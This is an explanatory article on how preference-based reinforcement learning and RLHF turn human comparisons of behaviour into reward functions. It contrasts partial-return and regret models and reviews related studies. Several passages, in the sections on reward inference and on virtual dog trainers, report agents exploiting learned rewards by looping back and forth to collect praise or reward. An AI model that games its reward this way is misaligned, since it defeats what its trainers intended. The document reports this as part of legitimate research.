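# Testing psychological models of how people compare behaviors

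## How comparisons of behavior are turned into a reward function

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program when nobody can write down exactly what it should achieve. People watch pairs of short recordings of the program's behavior and pick the one they prefer in each pair. An algorithm uses their choices to estimate a reward function, which assigns a number to each move the program could make. A second algorithm then trains the program to collect as much reward as possible. The same approach helps fine-tune the language models behind chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

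To turn people's answers into a reward function, the algorithm needs a preference model, a psychological formula for the probability that a person with given wishes picks one recording over the other. Researchers disagree about which formula is right. Some hold that people add up the rewards they see, while others hold that people judge the quality of the decisions or where the behavior is heading. Researchers also disagree about whether people's mistakes are random or come from mental shortcuts.

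### From a click to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. They could choose either clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. The researchers left declined pairs out of the data.

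Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the program acted in its environment while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) to increase the estimated reward. The second process took pairs of clips from this behavior and sent them to a person to compare. The third refitted the reward estimate to all the answers so far, and the learning algorithm used the improved estimate to continue training the policy. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach behaviors such as a backflip, which most people can recognize but few could demonstrate by controlling a simulated robot's joints.

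Later versions arrange these steps differently. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes an offline variant, in which the program never acts during training. It fits a reward function to comparisons of stored behavior, labels all the stored behavior with estimated rewards, and passes the labeled data to an off-the-shelf algorithm. In the version for language models, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt. The language model itself is the policy trained to earn the reward, and it is penalized for drifting too far from its starting point.

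### Reward, value and advantage on a one-row grid

Researchers describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. At each moment the program is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that *Markov* here means the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid in which every move subtracts one point until the vehicle reaches its goal. A single row of cells can illustrate the terms. The cells are numbered by their distance from the goal, and a delivery van is in cell 3. The state is the van's cell, the actions are moving toward the goal and moving away from it, and the reward is −1 for either action. The episode ends when the van reaches the goal.

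The *return* is the total reward from some moment to the end. (Many researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor; Knox and colleagues mostly do not, and the sums below leave it out.) The *state value*, written $V^*(s)$, is the return to expect from state $s$ if one acts optimally from there on. In cell 3 it is −3, since the goal is three moves away. The *action value* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. A move toward the goal gives −1 plus the value of cell 2, so −3 in all; a move away gives −1 plus the value of cell 4, so −5. The *optimal advantage* is the difference between the two quantities:

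$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The optimal advantage is 0 for the move toward the goal and −2 for the move away, which loses one point on the move and another on undoing it. Both moves have a reward of −1, but only the move away is a mistake. Much of the disagreement about preference models comes from this difference between a move's reward and how good the move is.

A *segment* is a sequence of states and actions, such as the van's trip from cell 3 to 2 to 1. It contains no reward information, so any numbers used in the comparison come from the person watching.

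### The preference model: a score and a choice rule

Nearly all the models in use have one form. Each segment gets a score $f$, and the difference between the two scores goes through the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\,[f(A)-f(B)]/T\right)}$$

The constant $T$ is the *temperature*, and it sets how noisy the answers are. As it approaches zero, the person always picks the segment with the higher score; as it grows, the answers approach coin flips. The formula gives these probabilities of choosing the higher-scoring segment:

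| Difference in score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98% | 88% |

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues liken it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Other researchers write the formula with a coefficient $\beta = 1/T$. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), Jeon, Milli and Dragan interpret $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Behavior that follows the formula is called noisy-rational or Boltzmann choice.

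In the common models, doubling every reward doubles the score differences, which has exactly the same effect as halving the temperature. Knox and colleagues, like many others, therefore fix the temperature at 1 and let the scale of the learned rewards reflect how noisy the choices are.

The formula has two separable parts, a score that represents what people judge when they watch a segment and a choice rule that represents how they turn that judgment into an answer. The choice rule here is the logistic function with its temperature. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) separate the two parts by writing the logistic rule with an unspecified utility, then substituting the segment's summed rewards (its partial return) or its summed optimal advantages (its negated regret).

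On the one-row grid, the choice of score greatly affects the predicted answer, even when the person's reward function and the choice rule stay the same. Suppose clip A shows the van going from cell 3 to 2 to 1, and clip B shows it going from 3 to 4 to 5. Each clip contains two moves with a reward of −1 each, so both summed rewards are −2, and the model predicts that 50% of answers favor A. The summed advantages are 0 for A and −4 for B, so at temperature 1 the model predicts that 98% of answers favor A.

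One can also keep the score fixed and change the choice rule. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one clip is plainly better. This assumption lowers the 98% prediction to about 93% and caps all predictions at 95%. If one viewer in ten picks clip B, viewers may be judging by something other than summed advantages, or they may be judging by summed advantages and sometimes pressing the wrong button. Answers about one pair of clips cannot distinguish these explanations, and neither can an experiment that changes the score and the rule together. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) therefore compare models that differ only in the score, and check their results under both a noiseless choice rule and the logistic one.

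The choice between the rival models matters when behavior unfolds over several steps. Most RLHF for language models treats a whole response as a single decision, and with only one decision per segment, the differences between the scores mostly disappear.

### Fitting the rewards

Given a preference model and a pile of answers, the learner looks for the reward function under which those answers were most probable. The usual yardstick is the *cross-entropy loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each observed answer:

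$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\text{answer}_i \mid \hat r)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the candidate reward function and $N$ is the number of answers. A verdict of "equally good" counts as half an answer for each side. Lower scores are better, and a useful model must score below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which is the score of a model that always predicts 50%.

Suppose that ten people see clips A and B, and eight choose A. A reward function that gives both clips the same score has a loss of 0.69. One that puts A ahead by 4 points has a higher loss, 0.82, because it assigns only a 2% chance to the answer two people chose, and the logarithm makes the loss large for confident errors. The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when A is ahead by about 1.39 points, where the predicted share choosing A matches the observed 80%. With thousands of different pairs, the score differences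 can't be tuned separately, because the same rewards contribute to the scores of many segments. The learner therefore starts from arbitrary rewards and repeatedly computes the loss and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers it.

In Jeon and colleagues' geometric picture, each comparison cuts the space of possible reward functions in half, provided the reward is a weighted sum of features and the person never errs. In their example, a robot can cross a rug or go around it. A person who picks the path around the rug rules out every reward function that favors walking on it. Their choice reveals nothing about the goal, since both paths reach it.

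After the fit, the remaining step is ordinary reinforcement learning. On small grids, Knox and colleagues use value iteration to compute the optimal policy for the estimated rewards. This method repeatedly updates the value of every state from the values of its neighbors until the values converge.

### Why the answers need a model

Turning comparisons into a reward function requires an assumption about how people answer, and that assumption has to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behavior. They prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Favoring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd combinations of reward function and planner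 are among the simplest, such as a person who cares about nothing and whose planner happens to produce the observed behavior. Their proof concerns observed actions, but the same problem arises with comparisons, since a vote for the left clip fits both a person who prefers that clip and a person who prefers the other one but reliably chooses badly.

The same answers can lead to different rewards, even under sensible assumptions about how people compare behaviors. In the example with eight votes out of ten, if people sum rewards, the votes imply that a move toward the goal is worth about 0.69 more in itself than a move away. If people sum advantages, the votes are consistent with a fixed penalty of about 0.35 for every move in either direction, provided people understand that driving away from the goal means more moves later.

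A person's mistaken beliefs can also lead a learner to infer the wrong reward function. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving by the left edge would reappear on the right. This person prefers the clip in which the robot heads left. A learner that knows the true map and treats this preference as a sound judgment of decision quality will infer a large reward on the left, where there is nothing the person wants.

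A mismatch between the preference model that the learner assumes and the way people answer is called *misspecification*. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a grid with one reward near the bottom and another at the top, too far away to be seen by a planner who looks at most four steps ahead. This planner goes to the bottom, and a learner that assumes noisy-rational choice infers that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. Across the tasks the paper tested, assuming the wrong kind of planner did far more damage to the inferred rewards than irrationality that the learner knew about.

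It is less clear how much a small mismatch matters. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also constructs such cases, but they require a person whose behavior departs from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset. The paper also proves that, under a smoothness condition that many natural biases satisfy, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate psychological model gives a tighter bound. Both papers study rewards inferred from what people do rather than from which clips they prefer, so small errors in a model of comparisons could still prove either minor or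 serious.

Two questions remain: which preference model (the score and choice rule together) describes how people compare behaviors, and when does the answer change the policy the program learns? The van shows why the second question needs separate treatment. A program built on the wrong assumption that people sum rewards might learn a reward of 0 for a move toward the goal and −0.69 for a move away. Those rewards misstate what the person values but still send the van straight to the goal. Adding one point to both rewards fits the votes equally well, but every move then earns a positive reward, so the van does best by driving back and forth forever.

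## The view that people add up the rewards they see

The simplest account of how people compare two clips is that they add up the good and bad things they see in each one and pick the clip with the better total. Every step has a reward, and whatever happened before the clip or will happen after it counts for nothing. The sum is the *partial return*, the part of the full return that falls inside the clip. With the logistic choice rule at temperature 1, it gives the partial return model:

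$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp\sum_t r(s_t^A,a_t^A)}{\exp\sum_t r(s_t^A,a_t^A)+\exp\sum_t r(s_t^B,a_t^B)}$$

### From robot clips to the standard formula

Christiano and colleagues brought this formula into deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Wilson and colleagues had used similar comparisons in 2012, but they assumed that reward measured the distance from a hidden target policy, and a computer generated all their answers. Christiano and colleagues let a neural network assign any reward to any observation and action, and they collected answers from real people. They left out discounting, in effect assuming that the viewer does not care when something happens in the clip.

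Their instructions to contractors described almost the same way of judging. Contractors were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and consider only events they saw. For Atari games, the instructions also told them to ignore how the program had got into its situation, so extra lives or a more advanced level did not count. Because the instructions told people to ignore the past and the future, the method's success with these answers is little evidence of how people compare clips without such instructions.

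Under this model, people add up the rewards of the steps, but the model leaves open how much each step is worth. For example, in a task where a robot arm should stay close to a dot, one instruction was to rank staying at an intermediate distance above being near for a while and far for a while. A sum can produce this ranking if the penalty grows faster than the distance. If the penalty is the squared distance, two steps at distance 1 have a total penalty of 2, while one step at distance 0 and one at distance 2 have a total penalty of 4.

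The formula is still the usual starting point in 2026. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, describe it as the model that most earlier work uses, and Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, say that the most common approach is a network that rates each step on its own. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, and *UBP2* (2026) use the plain sum. Other papers change it slightly. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* includes a temperature, while *OPRIDE* and *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) discount later rewards. Much of this work takes the formula as given and aims to use fewer comparisons, or none on a new task. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, also list ChatGPT and Llama 2 among the systems that developers fine-tuned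 under this assumption. For those systems, the sum has only one term, the reward for the whole response.

### The case for adding up

A viewer who adds up rewards does not have to plan. Someone watching a many-jointed robot for a second or two can see that it fell over, but probably can't say which movement would have been best. The regret model, which Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022, assumes that viewers can tell optimal behavior from suboptimal behavior. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less realistic where people have less expertise. Christiano and colleagues found that, for all but the shortest clips, the time people took to answer grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. That is consistent with viewers adding up rewards as they watch, but also with most other ways of watching a clip.

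The learner does not have to plan either. If the van's reward depends only on its direction, the total reward for two moves toward the goal exceeds that for two moves away by $2(r_{\text{toward}} - r_{\text{away}})$. The learner only has to count moves, and the fit is an ordinary logistic regression. To fit the same answers with regret, it would need the map and would have to recompute the value of every cell each time its estimate of the rewards changed. In 2022, Knox and colleagues avoided this repeated computation with an approximation. They calculated in advance what a set of policies would encounter from each state, then estimated the state values under any new reward function from the policies that did best under it. The estimate can be poor if the set contains no good policy for that reward function.

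Adding up also requires no assumption about what people believe, because the sum covers only the steps they see. The learner therefore doesn't have to guess at mistaken beliefs like those of the treasure seeker in the previous section. This advantage holds only if viewers ignore what might happen after the clip ends. If the treasure seeker votes for the robot that heads left because of where they expect it to go next, a learner that assumes summed rewards will attach a reward to moving left, which builds the false belief into the reward function.

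The main intuitive objection concerns tasks in which the reward is constant until the end, such as chess, go, soccer and any race to reach a goal (Knox et al., 2022). If only winning counts, any two clips from the middle of a chess game have equal sums, yet most players would prefer one to the other. A defender of the model can reply that the viewer's rewards need not match the official ones, and that some people enjoy seeing a queen captured. This reply makes the formula consistent with the players' preferences, but the "reward" may then include the viewer's sense of who is going to win. Knox and colleagues also prove that even perfectly consistent answers based on partial return can fail to determine the best policy.

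### When adding up and judging decisions agree

In one special case, the partial return and regret models make exactly the same predictions. When actions have certain outcomes, the state values in the middle of a segment cancel, and Knox and colleagues' formula for regret becomes

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

Suppose that two segments start in the same state and both end in terminal states, where the episode is over. The starting values are equal, so they cancel when one compares the two segments. The end values are both zero, because no reward can follow. Only the summed rewards remain:

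$$\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A) = \sum_t r_t^A - \sum_t r_t^B$$

The van example shows the agreement and how it fails. In the table, both models use temperature 1, and a clip that reaches the goal early continues with motionless frames that each have a reward of 0.

| Clip A | Clip B | Partial return: share choosing A | Regret: share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 3 straight to the goal | Cell 3 to 4, then back to the goal | 88% | 88% |
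| Cell 3 to 2 to 1 | Cell 3 to 4 to 5 | 50% | 98% |
| Cell 1 straight to the goal | Cell 3 straight to the goal | 88% | 50% |

In the first row, the detour adds two moves, and the difference is 2 under both models. In the second row, the pair from the previous section, neither clip reaches the goal, so the sums don't reflect that one van is now much closer to it. In the third row, the vans start in different cells and both drive perfectly, so A has the higher partial return only because it had less far to go. The models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. A winning lottery ticket has a higher partial return than a losing one, but buying either was the same decision and has the same regret.

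Comparisons of complete episodes from a fixed starting point therefore can't distinguish the two models if nothing is left to chance. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips instead of whole trajectories, which gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work for less than ten times the human effort. Their clips generally began in different states, which they acknowledged makes people's answers harder to interpret. The models' exact agreement doesn't extend to comparisons of such clips, the kind that made the formula popular.

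### A learned reward that seemed to look ahead

The 2017 experiments already gave a sign that the learned numbers might not be simple rewards. On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained from 1,400 comparisons did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues called this surprising and suggested that "perhaps" the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also rewarded steps toward the real reward, which makes learning easier. In their explanation, the procedure gives positive rewards to all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward.

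A program, not people, supplied the 1,400 labels, and it always chose the clip with the higher sum of true rewards, as in the partial return model. The result is therefore not evidence that people look ahead when they compare clips. The apparent anticipation must have come from the learning process, probably because each label covers a whole clip of 15 to 60 steps and doesn't show which step earned the reward. A movement that usually comes just before a burst of speed will often appear in winning clips, so the network learns to predict some reward for it.

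The same paper has weaker evidence about people. In the racing game Enduro, human raters tended to reward any progress toward passing other cars, and a policy trained on their answers outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. A viewer who thinks about what comes next would answer this way, but so would one who likes to see a car gaining on its rivals. The result also comes from a single training run. On a task with a four-legged robot, human answers again worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions asked raters to favor a robot standing upright.

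### Letting rewards depend on history

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, kept the sum but dropped two assumptions about what goes into it. One was that the reward depends only on the current state and action. Viewers see a clip in order, so an early event can color their view of a later one. The other was that every moment counts equally. Here Kim and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on people's sensitivity to remarkable moments. Their score for a segment $\sigma$ of $H$ steps is

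$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t(\sigma)\,\hat r(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t)$$

The reward $\hat r$ at step $t$ depends on the clip up to that step, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the entire clip. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, learns both. Setting every weight to 1 and ignoring the history makes the model the same as the original. Kim and colleagues use the weights only to explain people's answers, and train the policy on the unweighted, history-dependent rewards.

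History can matter when a robot is learning a double backflip, because its pose in midair doesn't show whether it is on its first or second rotation. A reward based on the pose alone therefore can't give extra reward for the second rotation. With the new model and 300 human comparisons, a one-legged robot learned to flip twice per jump, but it failed to learn this with a reward that ignored history.

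The main tests used a four-legged robot in a maze (AntMaze), two walking or hopping robots, and a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. Kim and colleagues labeled the clips themselves, comparing 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset. They also repeated the experiment with a scripted teacher, a program that summed the benchmark's own rewards with equal weights. The table gives the trained policies' average scores. For the maze and locomotion tasks, a score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to expert behavior. The robot-arm scores are percentages of successful attempts.

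| Tasks | Plain sum, human labels | Preference Transformer, human labels | Plain sum, scripted labels | Preference Transformer, scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 20 | 49 | 26 | 50 |
| Locomotion | 62 | 84 | 80 | 80 |
| Robot arm | 73 | 75 | 77 | 78 |

These results are poor evidence about psychology because they measure how well the robots performed, not how accurately the model predicted answers outside its training data. On AntMaze, the new model also had a large advantage when the labels came from a program that used neither history nor unequal weights. That advantage can't depend on capturing a human habit, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the history helps produce a better-shaped reward.

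The locomotion results look more promising, since the new model helped with human labels but not with scripted ones. Yet most of that difference may come from how carefully the researchers trained the plain model. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) used the same human labels with a plain sum, tuned it carefully and trained it on random sub-sections of the clips. This version was tested on eight tasks, not including AntMaze, and beat the published Preference Transformer scores on five. It averaged about 88 on locomotion and 80 on the robot arm, although results on some tasks varied widely between runs.

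Kim and colleagues also found that human labelers often disagreed with the scripted teacher. In one pair, the scripted teacher chose the robot that was closer to the goal, while the human chose the other because the first had flipped over. This shows that the labelers were not summing the benchmark's rewards, but they could still have been summing rewards of their own that included a penalty for falling. They were also following written instructions to mark down a robot that was falling or heading the wrong way, even if it was nearer to the goal.

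Yuan and colleagues later extended the fix to larger groups of people. They combine four history-dependent reward functions, in proportions that vary from clip to clip, and train them partly on crowdsourced labels from 100 annotators. Their method had the best average in each of three groups of tasks, though no method was best on every task. Their method still turns each clip into a sum before applying the logistic rule.

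That shared form is too flexible to support a claim about how people judge. The reward at the last step can depend on everything in the clip, so a large enough network can reproduce almost any score, including regret. Even the plain sum is somewhat flexible, because an optimal advantage is also a number assigned to a single step. Knox and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network fitted to people's choices may have learned advantages that researchers then mistake for rewards, which could explain why the summing assumption works so well in practice.

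## The view that people judge the quality of decisions

In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people compare two clips by how well the agent acted in each, given the situation it started in. They measure this by *regret*, the expected return lost through the agent's decisions. A clip of perfect decisions has zero regret, however bad the situation, and every mistake increases regret. The model keeps the logistic choice rule and uses negated regret as the score, so it predicts that viewers tend to pick the clip with less regret.

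### How the formula works

Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome. Before a move, the most the agent can still earn is $V^*(s_t)$. After the move, it has received the reward $r_t$ and can earn at most $V^*(s_{t+1})$ more. The regret of the move is the difference:

$$\text{regret}_t = V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big]$$

When the van in cell 3 moves away from the goal to cell 4, its regret is −3 − (−1 − 4) = 2. Moving on to cell 5 adds −4 − (−1 − 5) = 2. Written out in full, the sum is

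$$\big[V^*(3) - r_1 - V^*(4)\big] + \big[V^*(4) - r_2 - V^*(5)\big] = V^*(3) - \big[r_1 + r_2 + V^*(5)\big]$$

The value of cell 4 appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. In a longer clip, the values of all states between the first and the last cancel in the same way. This leaves the formula from the previous section.

The trip from cell 3 to 4 to 5 therefore has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4, and the trip from 3 to 2 to 1 has a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. Both trips have a partial return of −2, so partial return predicts an even split. The difference of 4 in regret gives the 98% preference for driving toward the goal in the earlier examples. Knox and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a similar pair of two-move clips and suspect that most readers will share this preference.

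When outcomes depend on chance, the formula above confuses good decisions with good luck. Knox and colleagues therefore add a correction to each move, equal to how well it turned out minus how well one could have expected it to turn out:

$$\text{luck}_t = \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big] - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The bracket cancels the one in the move's regret and leaves $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, which is the negated optimal advantage. The regret of a whole segment is then

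$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

A lottery ticket shows what the correction does. Suppose a ticket costs 2 points and has a 10% chance of paying 10. Buying it loses 1 point on average, so the best decision is not to buy.

| Clip | Reward | Regret before correction | Luck | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys and wins | 8 | −8 | 9 | 1 |
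| Buys and loses | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Without the correction, the winner's regret is negative, as if the agent had done better than optimal. The correction gives both buyers the same regret of 1 point. The regret model then predicts that 73% of viewers will prefer the clip with no ticket to the clip with the winning ticket, while the partial return model predicts that almost everyone will prefer the clip with the winning ticket.

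### The case for regret

Knox and colleagues' other example has two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the other, the car starts out on the point of crashing and escapes with a scrape, which is the best it could have done. To put numbers on this, suppose that a scrape costs 5 points and the crash will cost 50:

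| Clip | Partial return | Start value | End value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −50 | 50 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The partial return model predicts that over 99% of viewers will prefer the car that is about to crash, because the clip ends before the crash. The regret model predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the escape.

The example of the car that escapes is a good argument against ignoring what lies outside the clip, but a weaker argument that people judge decisions, because that car made the better decisions and also has the better prospects. When outcomes are certain, regret equals the negative of the change in expected return, so only tasks with an element of chance, like the lottery, can distinguish judging decisions from judging prospects.

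Regret also has an advantage for the learner. Because only optimal segments have zero regret, Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to identify the optimal policies. Their experiment with human participants, covered in a later section, also favored regret over partial return.

### Whether viewers know enough

The main objection to the regret model is that viewers may not recognize good decisions. A beginner who watches a grandmaster give up a queen to force a win will probably think the move is a blunder. The regret model uses the true state values, so it predicts that the beginner will admire the move. A learner that relies on the model will therefore treat the beginner's failure to understand the move as evidence of what the beginner wants.

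Knox and colleagues compare their assumption to a common one in imitation learning, where algorithms learn from human demonstrations and assume these are optimal or nearly so. They also designed their experiment to make it somewhat harder for their own assumption to hold. Participants could easily spot bad driving on the delivery map but had trouble working out the best route from most cells. The regret model still predicted their answers better than partial return did.

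That reply works for viewers who are only moderately ignorant. Viewers who can spot only large mistakes will still judge many pairs as the regret model predicts, because large mistakes make large differences in regret. But Knox and colleagues had taught their participants the rules and the rewards, let them practice driving, and excluded data from those who scored poorly on a comprehension test. Someone seeing a many-jointed robot for the first time has had no such preparation.

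The model also assumes that viewers prefer a good decision even when bad luck leads to a bad outcome. Knox and colleagues, however, suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they use. They collected their human data on a task with no randomness, so the data could not test the model's assumption.

### How people train virtual dogs

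Earlier studies of people who train agents with rewards and punishments suggested that people use this feedback to judge the agent's decisions. These studies also raise the question of whether people compare an action with the best possible one, as the regret model assumes, or with what the agent usually does.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, recruited online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The dog followed a script that, depending on the group, had it cross the forbidden cells ("bad"), take a permitted detour ("alright") or take the best permitted route ("good") in its first two attempts. In the third attempt, the dog took the detour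 in every group.

If people compare each action with the best one, they should give the first step of the detour the same negative feedback in every group. If they instead compare each action with the dog's habits, their feedback should be positive after bad behavior, neutral after alright behavior and negative after good behavior.

| Earlier behavior | Compared with the best action | Compared with the dog's habits | Mean feedback observed |
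|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Negative | Positive | 9.8 |
| Alright | Negative | Zero | −18.3 |
| Good | Negative | Negative | −10.8 |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that the others punished, which a fixed standard can't explain. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles an advantage relative to the agent's current policy $\pi$, or $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$. But their data don't fit that formula perfectly either. A dog that repeated its usual detour should have received neutral feedback, but it got the most negative average of the three groups (though not significantly lower than the "good" group's). Perhaps people give credit for improvement and otherwise judge the agent against the best route, or perhaps they lose patience with a repeated mistake.

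MacGlashan and colleagues turned their conclusion into an algorithm called COACH, which makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the feedback it receives. Because COACH treats the feedback itself as the advantage, it doesn't need to learn a separate estimate of the state values. They used it to teach five behaviors to a physical robot. They point out that an action's advantage relative to the current policy shrinks as the agent adopts that action, so a trainer who gives feedback this way can gradually stop praising it.

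*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people intend their rewards as something for the learner to collect. If a dog gets a treat for each step forward along a path and nothing for stepping back, it can earn endless treats by walking back and forth. A trainer who expects the dog to maximize treats should avoid creating such loops, but one who uses treats to mean "that was right" has no reason to avoid them.

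In the first experiment, participants saw 24 different dogs take one step each on a three-by-three grid. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. Of 39 participants, 36 gave feedback that would reward a dog more than it punished it for walking in at least one loop, even by the participants' own estimates of how dogs weigh scolding against praise. In three later experiments with 180 people each, participants trained programs that learned as they went. Participants succeeded with programs that interpreted feedback as a sign of the correct action. Programs that maximized reward learned to stay on the path but often walked around on it collecting praise, and participants did not reduce the praise to stop them.

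This is strong evidence against treating human feedback as a reward to add up over time, but only some participants judged decisions in the way the regret model requires. Ho and colleagues grouped participants in the first experiment by their feedback patterns. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged the tile the dog stepped onto, praising the dog for being on the path even when it was walking the wrong way. Their feedback looks more like a reward for being in a permitted place. Most of these 16 mentioned the goal of reaching the house when asked to describe the task, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't explain their feedback.

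Praise also faded more slowly than an advantage relative to the current policy would. In one experiment, after a dog had performed perfectly for seven days in a row, participants still gave its correct steps along the path an average score of about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. By then, their advantage would have fallen to zero.

Both studies are limited as evidence about how people compare clips. Participants were trying to teach, they rated single steps, and the experimenters had told them what the dog should do, so the studies don't show that people can recognize good decisions in an unfamiliar task. An agent's habits may also affect judgments less in a comparison. If both clips show the same program at the same stage of training, viewers have little reason to give one extra credit for improvement, but they have more reason to when the clips come from different stages.

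### Learning a policy without learning a reward

The regret model took a lot of computation to use because it required repeated estimates of state values. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that needs neither the reward function nor the state values.

Their method, CPL, relies on a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable. A constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ no longer always takes the best action. It takes each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$, and the state value, which now includes future bonuses, is exactly the number that makes the probabilities add up to one:

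$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\alpha}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{A^*(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

Taking logarithms gives $A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a\mid s)$. The advantage of an action and the probability that the optimal policy takes it are therefore the same information in two forms. Hejna and colleagues put the second form into the regret model and replace the unknown optimal policy with the policy $\pi$ that they are training. Leaving out discounting, the probability of preferring clip A is

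$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{\exp \sum_A \alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\exp \sum_A \alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + \exp \sum_B \alpha\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The learner adjusts the policy to lower the cross-entropy loss, which makes the actions in chosen clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips. This trains the policy directly, so there is no second stage of reinforcement learning.

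In the van example, suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, the policy moves toward the goal with the same probability $p$ in every cell, and eight in ten viewers prefer the clip with two moves toward the goal to the clip with two moves away. The formula then reduces to $p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$, which equals 0.8 when $p$ is two-thirds. To match the viewers' preferences, CPL learns a policy that moves toward the goal two-thirds of the time, without estimating what any move is worth.

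Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited answers that follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, and some of them favor actions that appear in no clip. The researchers therefore give the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favors policies that stick to actions in the data.

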